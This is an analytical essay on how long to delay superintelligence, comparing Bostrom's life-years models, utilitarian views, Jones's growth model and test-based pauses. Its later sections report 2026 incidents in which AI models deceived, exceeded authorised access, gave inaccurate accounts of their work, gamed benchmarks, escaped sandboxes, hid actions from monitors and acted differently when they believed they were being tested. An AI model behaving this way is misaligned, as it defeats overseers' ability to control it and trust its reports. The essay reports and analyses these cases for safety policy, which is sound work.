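Some of these benefits don't require superintelligence. A ban on training stronger models leaves people free to use the existing ones, so it forgoes only the growth that better models would have added. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue during a delay, with help from narrow AI. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Trials would also slow a superintelligence's treatments, though perhaps less.

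Even partial medical progress would make a longer delay worthwhile. In case A, halving the death rate before launch would lengthen the best wait for people now alive from 9.4 years to about 15. In Bostrom's more extreme example, people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry no more risk of death for them than waiting ten years does today.

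One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that it never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity research is. The criticism is fair because the main results assume that death rates stay the same until launch. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but AI might speed it up before superintelligence exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later medicine could revive people who die during the delay. If everyone who died were preserved and had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait in case A would be about 17 years. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone uses them, so at present they do little to reduce the losses from waiting.

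### Ten million years for one percentage point

Under the impersonal standard, these losses matter much less. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should make technology as safe as possible rather than develop it as fast as possible. He does accept that each year of delay loses an enormous amount of good, since advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe.

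Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, if the future would otherwise last a billion years and each year is equally valuable, 10 million years is 1% of the total. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

In case A, the first year of research lowers the risk by five percentage points, which would justify a delay of 50 million years by this reckoning. The best wait is far shorter because research soon removes most of the risk. If lost time were the only drawback of waiting, it would be about 170 years, by which point the risk would have fallen to about one in 100 million. The earlier calculation gave 38 years because it also included a 0.1% yearly chance that some other catastrophe would end civilisation.

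Reducing the risk by one percentage point has a very different value under the existing-people standard. At the start of case A, it adds 14 expected life-years per person, which is worth a delay of about ten months.

Some people reject the impersonal standard because it gives almost no weight to the interests of everyone now alive. Others reject the existing-people standard because it implies that human extinction doesn't matter as long as everyone now alive has a good life first. Most people probably care about both, but the value of delay differs so much between the two standards that even a little weight on the distant future can largely determine the result.

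### Whether a future run by AI would have value

*Astronomical Waste* applies most clearly to a catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, that would destroy civilisation and leave nothing behind. But an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. Some critics of delay argue that if its members were conscious and had good lives, a utilitarian shouldn't count the whole future as lost. They conclude that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species that isn't part of utilitarianism.

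The critics still think it would be terrible for everyone alive to die, but that harm falls on existing people, whom waiting also harms. Suppose a ten-year pause lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. It saves about 80 million lives in expectation, while more than 600 million people die during the pause. If superintelligence would have saved most of them, the pause does more harm than good to people now alive.

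Defenders of delay reply that nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious or have lives worth living. They also expect that an AI that took over would want different things from people, and so would fill the universe with things of little value. Future humans would probably share more of our values, because they would inherit much of our biology and culture. The critics answer that AIs also learn from human data, and that ignorance about their lives is no reason to assume they would be worse than ours. Some defenders accept that they care about humanity's survival for its own sake. This is consistent, but it concedes the critics' point that the argument isn't purely utilitarian.

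The disagreement is easier to assess with numbers. Let a be the value of a future run by misaligned AI, as a fraction of the value of a future after a successful launch. The expected value of launching is then

(1 − R) + R × a = 1 − (1 − a) × R

A misaligned AI with valuable successors therefore has the same effect as a lower risk. In case A under the impersonal standard, the best wait falls from 38 years to about 31 if a is 0.5, and to about 16 if a is 0.9. The argument for delay disappears only if the AI's future would be almost as good as ours. If its civilisation would contain more suffering than happiness, a is negative and the best wait is longer than 38 years.

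Someone who has no idea whether a is 0 or 1 should use about one half, which still supports decades of delay in case A. The critics are right that the value of AI lives needs an argument, but uncertainty about it doesn't make haste the better choice.

### How far ahead people care about

For people now alive, the simple model gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom tests this assumption, first by applying a 3% discount rate, so that each year counts about 3% less than the one before. The rate represents only impatience, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying.

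Discounting makes a long life much less valuable. At 3%, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years at full value, and an average of 1,400 more years is worth only about 33. Launching now is therefore better than never launching only if the risk is below 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. In case C with the risk fixed at 50%, discounting changes the best choice for people now alive from launching immediately to never launching.

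If ρ is the discount rate, the level of risk at which people should stop waiting becomes

R(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

In case A, discounting lowers the stopping level from about 19% to 15% and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Its effect is much larger when safety progress is slower.

Bostrom then supposes that life after launch is twice as good as life today. Finally, he assumes that extra years have diminishing value, so that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Most people seem to have these preferences, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The table gives some of his results, with the thresholds calculated from his assumptions.

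| Assumptions | Risk 50%, progress 10% (case A) | Risk 50%, progress 1% | Risk 80%, progress 1% | Launching now is better than never if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | launch at once | 14.3 years | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 44% |
| 3%, and life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | launch at once | 27.1 years | 72% |
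| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | somewhere between 50% and 80% |

Discounting can also shorten the wait, because impatient people care more about starting a better life soon than about living extra centuries. If life after launch is twice as good, the best wait in case A is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years at 3%. However good life after launch might be, people in case A with a 3% discount rate should still wait about 3.6 years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

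Bostrom says these changes don't overturn his basic result. That is true in case A, where the best wait is 6 to 12 years in every version, but not when safety progress is slow. With a risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice ranges from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, depending on how people value the future.

### Growth against survival

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in terms of income. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the basic model, described in notes on an earlier talk by Jones (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer but adds to the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility people get from consumption.

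Suppose AI raises consumption by a rate g a year and carries an extinction risk of δ a year. After T years, with today's consumption set to 1, the planner's total is

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Using AI for longer is worthwhile until

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so at some point they should stop.

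The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports an example with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, in which people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a 50-fold rise in income. This result assumes that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption and that utility is u(c) = 6 + ln(c). The planner uses AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk is 33%.

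But the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility). If u(c) = 7 − 1/c, a year of life and a small rise in income are each worth the same today as under the previous utility function, but the planner stops after only 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4.4%. The utility of a year is 6 today and can't exceed 7 however high incomes rise, so people soon have little to gain by risking their lives for more money.

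Longer life loses its value more slowly than extra income does as people become rich. With the second utility function, people would accept at most a 14% risk of immediate extinction in return for unlimited income but, if they didn't discount the future, up to 50% for doubling their remaining years at today's income. Bostrom, summarizing the published model, likewise says that the best length of time to use AI depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function, and that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality.

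Longer life is probably the most important forgone benefit. For people who are already comfortable, a delay that only postponed higher incomes would be a small loss compared with even a few percentage points of extinction risk.

In Jones's basic model, using AI later doesn't make it safer, so the model is closer to case C than to case A. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extends the model to include safety progress. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases.

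### People who cannot wait

The average also hides differences among people now alive. In case A, someone who can expect to live ten more years does best if launch comes in about four months, while someone who can expect 60 more does best if it comes in nearly 13 years. Poverty and illness can favor an earlier launch just as old age does, because people whose present lives are bad have less to lose.

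A *prioritarian* gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from it and less time to wait. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he finds that this only partly offsets their lower life expectancy.

If the worse off get priority, how long to delay advanced AI depends on who counts as worse off. Priority goes to the old if it is people with few years left, and to the young, who can wait, if it is people who haven't yet lived long. One might also think that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would support a considerably longer delay.

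Bostrom rejects that last view because people may tire of old age for reasons that medicine could remove, such as pain and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value living longer, but it can't show how much anyone would value an extra thousand years.

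Giving priority to the worse off would be a poor reason to hurry if they never received the benefits. Several commenters pointed out that the rich might keep life extension for themselves. If only the 3,000 richest people could live for another 1,400 years, the average remaining life would rise by about four hours. If 1% of people could live that long, launching now would be better than never launching, but only if the risk was below about 25%.

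### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Haggstrom objects that the model ignores what people want. He expects that if you asked an ordinary person what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would think you were mad. Other critics say more specifically that people want their children to have good lives and humanity to survive.

Bostrom replies that concern for relatives may lead an old person to want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but may lead a young person to want an earlier one for the sake of a parent. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out, and he accepts that it belongs in the impersonal analysis he has postponed.

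Even a small willingness to sacrifice for future generations changes the result. One commenter calculated the best launch date for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. By the same method, the wait in case A rises from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The effect is this large because waiting a few years too long does relatively little harm to people now alive.

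Another commenter objects that the simplest version of the model would recommend launching even if this were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would be appalled by such a launch, yet for future generations, a 97% chance that everyone dies would be even worse than the certain death of 97% of people.

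Bostrom answers that the simplest model is only about when life expectancy rises, not about which risks are acceptable. He adds that killing some of the population in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the outcomes are equally good, and that some people object to the lottery's unequal outcomes. These replies explain why someone might reject the lottery and still accept a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. They don't remove the difficulty for anyone who wants humanity to survive, because the gamble threatens that survival more than the lottery does.

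Haggstrom's other main complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom says that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He also expects the real decision about AI to come from a process that is far from ideal. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery fails because nobody can opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. A delay also binds people who haven't agreed to it, including some who will die before it ends, so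 a vote would be as relevant to a long pause as to a launch.

### What a launch would have delivered

Delay causes all of these losses only if the launch would have succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delaying a safe superintelligence would lead to deaths, but reply that a misaligned one "kills exactly the same people". In a year of delay, 62 million people die. The table shows how many of them a launch at the start of that year would have saved, assuming a successful superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths.

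| Situation | Chance that launch succeeds | Deaths in a year of delay that launch would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, today | 50% | 31 million |
| Case A, after 9.4 years | 81% | 50 million |
| Case B, before the route is complete | 5% | 3 million |
| Case B, after the route is complete | 90% | 56 million |
| Case C, catastrophe certain | 0% | none |

In case A, Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is only half right at the start and becomes weaker each year. In case B, it is nearly right for 25 years, and then a year of delay suddenly leads to about 18 times as many deaths as before.

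Discounting hardly weakens the argument for waiting in case B. At a 3% discount rate, launching immediately gives each person now alive the equivalent of 1.6 years, never launching gives 18, and launching after 25 years gives 21. Most of the gain from the pause comes from not being killed by an immediate launch, and people would get that part even if the alternative route failed.

In case C with a moderate fixed risk, whether to launch at all depends on how much people value a longer life. If catastrophe is certain, a ban on superintelligence gives up no benefits that a launch could have provided. But a ban that also stopped narrow medical AI would still lead to deaths, because those tools could save people without a launch.

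## Choosing a delay without knowing which belief is true

Nobody knows which of the three cases is closest to the truth. People now alive do best with a delay of about nine years in case A and 25 years in case B. In case C, if catastrophe is certain, they do best if AI is never launched. Someone who has to choose a delay can give each case a probability and average the results.

### Averaging over the three cases

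Someone who puts 50% on case A and 25% on each of the others can expect a ten-year wait to give

0.5 × 909 + 0.25 × 63 + 0.25 × 9 ≈ 473

life-years per person now alive. The table gives the same average for other waits, and for someone who is more confident in case A. "Success" is the chance that civilisation survives until launch and the launch goes well, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

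| Launch after | Life-years, if A/B/C are 50/25/25% likely | Success, 50/25/25% | Life-years, 80/10/10% | Success, 80/10/10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 368 | 26% | 567 | 41% |
| 10 years | 473 | 42% | 734 | 66% |
| 25 years | 548 | 69% | 664 | 84% |

For people now alive, waiting 25 years is best with the first set of probabilities and waiting ten years is best with the second. Launching at once is the worst of the three options with both sets. Under the impersonal standard, waiting 25 years is best with both.

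The choice between waiting ten years and 25 depends mostly on how likely case B is compared with case A. Waiting 25 years instead of ten loses 168 life-years in case A and gains 630 in case B, so the longer wait is better if case B is more than about 27% as likely as case A. The probability of case C has almost no effect, because if launching is certain to kill everyone, the later date gives people only about ten more years of life. Two people can therefore disagree a great deal about whether alignment is impossible and still agree on how long to wait.

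If case C means a fixed 50% risk of catastrophe instead of certain catastrophe, the three waits give 543, 609 and 642 life-years with the first set of probabilities. The longest wait is still best, but by a smaller margin.

Averaging the risk first and then finding the best date gives the right answer only with a separate average for each date. Expected life-years fall in proportion to the risk, so calculating them from the average risk across the three cases at year ten gives the same 473.

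Averaging the inputs instead is a mistake. With the first set of probabilities, the average risk today is about 74%. The average rate of safety progress is 5% a year, because research lowers the risk by 10% a year in case A and, for the first 25 years, doesn't lower it in the other cases. Bostrom's formula for the best wait then gives about 16 years. But a 16-year wait is worth only about 448 life-years, less than a wait of either ten or 25 years. It is too long for case A and too short for case B, and the formula doesn't account for this because the averaged inputs don't match any of the cases.

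Averaging possible rates of progress causes a similar error. Suppose the risk today is 50%, and research is equally likely to lower it by 20% a year or not at all. The average rate is 10%, as in case A. But the average risk after ten years is 28%, not the 17% that a steady 10% rate would give, because the risk is still 50% if research makes no progress. The best wait also falls from 9.4 years to about 5.5, because waiting helps only if research works, and in that case most of the gain comes early.

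### The value of finding out

These averages assume that people choose a date now and keep to it. Suppose instead that ten years of delay revealed which case was true. In case A, people would launch then. In case B, they would continue until the alternative route was ready, and in case C they would never launch. With the first set of probabilities, the plan is worth

0.5 × 909 + 0.25 × 693 + 0.25 × 40 ≈ 638

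life-years per person, 90 more than the best of the fixed waits. With the second set it is worth about 801, a gain of 66. Learning is worth less there because someone who is already 80% sure of case A will less often change course.

Learning which case is true before year ten would add almost nothing, because people should wait at least nine years in all three cases. Learning it only after 20 years would lower the plan's value to about 590 life-years, because many people would have died waiting in a world where launching had been reasonable for a decade. Early knowledge is worth much more if case C means a fixed 50% risk, because people who knew they were in that case would launch today.

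Under the impersonal standard, telling case A from case B matters little, because the best wait in case A is about 38 years and the alternative route in case B would be ready by then. Learning which case is true is valuable mainly because it could reveal case C before anyone launches. The value of finding that out depends on how good the future could be without superintelligence.

Ten years of delay would not fully reveal which belief is true, so the 638 is an upper limit. The practical question is how much of the gain imperfect evidence can provide.

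### Bostrom's model of safety tests

Bostrom examines a version of this problem in which nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI system is. The risk of launching it could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker initially treats all seven as equally likely. Safety research then reduces the risk on the schedule described earlier, with a burst of progress once AGI exists.

The decision-maker runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. The appendix to Bostrom's paper explains that a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the seven levels, multiplying each by the chance that a system at that level would have produced that result and then rescaling them to add up to one.

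If AGI is possible today, the average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test, about two months later. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, while a fail raises it to about 64%. Later tests are further apart as progress slows. If the risk falls by 5% a year after the initial burst, the next three tests come after about seven months, 20 months and six years.

A computer finds whether launching or waiting is better for each combination of date and test results, working backwards from the last date. The table compares the outcome of this strategy with that of the best fixed pause, chosen by someone who starts with the same uncertainty but has no tests. Bostrom again counts only people now alive and discounts future years.

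| Years until AGI is possible | Steady safety progress per year | Average pause, no tests | Average pause, with tests | Average risk at launch, no tests | Average risk at launch, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
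| 20 | 5% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |

Tests can shorten the pause and raise the average risk at launch. In the second row, they cut the pause by two years and raise the risk slightly. Without tests, the decision-maker has to hold every system back for six years in case it is dangerous, whereas testing lets systems that keep passing launch early. In the first row, a system that really started at 1% waits 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99% waits 8.9 years.

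A policy that responds to each test result does better than any fixed launch date, but the improvement is small in Bostrom's model, at most 3.6% in expected utility. He attributes this partly to the tests being infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that real tests could also help by showing researchers what to work on next.

In a related result that Gan cites, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee, however people learn about a technology's dangers. Gan's own guarantee has to hold without such learning.

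However, Bostrom's tests don't help much in deciding among cases A, B and C. All seven of his possible systems become safer at the same proportional rate, so each is a version of case A with a different starting risk. His tests measure how dangerous a system is now, but deciding among the cases requires evidence about whether more research will make later systems safer.

### What would count as evidence

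Anthropic described a similar choice in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. In its optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but substantial scientific and engineering work could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and the company's job would be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm. The intermediate scenario resembles case A, and the pessimistic one resembles case C. The essay has no separate scenario for case B.

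The essay also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, which remains the main difficulty. If case A is true, a method that fixes a problem in one model should generally work on the next, measured misbehaviour should fall as research grows, and problems should not keep returning in new forms. But people who believe case B also expect many fixes to work until AI becomes much more capable. Success with current models is therefore weaker evidence for case A than repeated failure would be against it.

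Suppose someone initially gives case A a 50% probability and the other two cases 25% each. They expect a particular fix to carry over to a stronger model with 90% probability in case A and 60% in the other two. If the fix carries over, the probability of case A rises only to 60%, and a 25-year wait is still better than a ten-year one. If it doesn't, the probability of case A falls to 20%. Ten years becomes the better wait once case A reaches about 66%, which would take two independent successes of this kind.

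*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that fixes carry over. Its automated researchers, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions.

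For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. Methods chosen for further testing still worked when used to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Training towards a single benchmark did not produce fixes that generalised, so the breadth of the tests seems to matter a good deal.

After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent team's result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

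In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, as it would need to if AI is to help align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

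Results like these could shorten the best wait even for someone who still gives case A only a 50% chance. If automation made safety progress in case A as fast as the 64% a year that Gan fitted, a three-year wait would be worth about 653 life-years at probabilities of 50/25/25%, and a 25-year wait only 562. But nobody has shown that automated research reduces the risk from superintelligence that quickly, or at all. Chen and colleagues could work only on failures that already have tests, and they did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also suspect that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Experiments on such failures would be slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

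Other evidence of progress has a similar weakness. *Anthropic's Claude AI Achieves Breakthrough on Misalignment* (Baruo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it had reduced behaviour such as blackmail from 96% in earlier models to almost zero in simulated dilemmas designed to test for it. But within months, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It admits that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but says that improving monitoring and stopping models from exploiting flaws in their training tasks become harder as models advance.

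Over the same period, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low in February to low in a report published in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both ratings are judgments, and neither measures the risk from launching superintelligence, but under the simplest version of case A the rating should not have gone up.

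OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. The company planned to release the model in October but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond what users had authorised, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, and that OpenAI finds it hard to encourage this persistence while keeping an agent within its limits.

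It is encouraging that the tests found the problem before release, but discouraging that a newer model from one of the best-funded safety programmes was less honest than the one before. The previous model was not a safe baseline either. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same underlying model for future versions, look for the cause, and use training that rewards the right behaviour. Whether that works, and whether the problem stays fixed in the next generation, will be better evidence than the decision to shelve the model.

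So far, developers seem able to fix most problems that they can measure, but more capable models keep producing problems that nobody had measured. This pattern is evidence against the optimistic scenario of 2023. It fits case B and a slow version of case A. We can infer little about case C from it, because difficulty with today's models doesn't show that the problem is insoluble. Someone who began 2026 at 50/25/25% probably has no good reason to have moved far from those odds.

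### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also paused some of their work in 2026. These pauses were much smaller than those in the running example, but they show what companies do with the time and how they decide to resume.

Anthropic's first pause followed a series of security incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which its models reached the internet during outside evaluations because of a configuration error, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. At the end of August it announced that testing would resume. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the changes, including better containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers,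 changes to the models, and the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work. An independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was planned but had not started.

OpenAI's September pause began after an agent in a training run got through a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

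The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened network access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed training on 1 October. It made the fairly modest claim that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding what they were doing.

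The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

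An incident triggered each pause, the company itself decided when to resume, and most of the reported improvements were in security. Better containment is valuable, particularly if companies later want to study a dangerous system in the laboratory, but it provides very little evidence about whether case A is true. OpenAI could repair a network in 11 days, but in case A, 11 days of alignment research lowers the risk at launch by only about 0.16 percentage points.

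The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra responded more directly to evidence about alignment, but it stopped a release and let the underlying research continue. Anthropic's postponement of its next large training run is closer to a policy that responds to evidence, because its length depends partly on the state of the company's safeguards. In a pause meant for learning, developers would also have to say beforehand which results would lead them to resume, keep waiting or abandon a method, and then test their fixes on a stronger model after its ordinary training.

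### When tests fail or nobody acts on them

The most serious objection to relying on tests is that they may pass an unsafe system. Bostrom's model allows for bad luck, but it assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. That may not hold for a system that can tell when people are testing it. Mythos 5 shows how much a model's beliefs about its situation can matter. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of an incident in which the model recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The letter also says that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

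Repeated testing can also make a risky system more likely to pass. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 40% risk passes a single test 60% of the time. If developers could run the same test three times and report the best result, it would pass 94% of the time. Chen and colleagues found similar behavior in their automated researchers. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. Companies under pressure to launch would be tempted to do the same.

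An imperfect test can still be worth having. Suppose a review after ten years always recognises case A, but sometimes mistakes case B or C for it and allows a launch. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 50%, 25% and 25%, the review is better for people now alive than a fixed 25-year wait as long as the error rate is below about 54%, because the review saves so many life-years in case A. Someone who cares about future generations should demand a much more accurate test, because by that standard waiting 25 years in case A does little harm.

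Launching at year ten in case B is a much worse mistake than needlessly waiting until year 25 in case A, including for people alive now. The tests should therefore be strict, even if they hold back some systems that are ready.

Decision-makers might also ignore a bad result. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing and able to act on them. Ignoring a correct warning has the same effect as never getting one, so the 54% limit applies to the combined chance of the two failures. If there is a 30% chance that the test misses the danger and a 40% chance that officials would launch despite a warning, the combined chance of a wrongful launch is 58%. That is above the limit, so people now alive would do better with the fixed wait. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of its own tests, but a company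 would be under far more pressure to launch if the product were superintelligence and a rival were close behind.

Bostrom also raises the opposite danger, that governments keep extending the delay until it is effectively permanent. If the ten-year plan has more than about a 15% chance of turning into a permanent ban, a fixed wait that reliably ends after 25 years is better for people now alive. Above about 45%, even launching immediately is better for them than the ten-year plan.

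A delay is less likely to continue forever if people treat a missed deadline as evidence. Suppose the alternative route isn't ready in year 25. In case B it would have been, so someone who started at 50/25/25% and has learned nothing else can now rule out case B, leaving a two-thirds chance of case A and a one-third chance of case C. Launching then has about a 36% risk of catastrophe, but gives each survivor around 900 more years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches, so the delay should end by the existing-people standard.

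The researchers working on the route would probably say they needed another ten years, and they might be right. Their claim would be easier to judge if they had said at the start what they expected to achieve by years five, ten and 15. An extension would be reasonable if the work had met each target until recently, but if it had missed them all, the new date would deserve little more trust than the old one.
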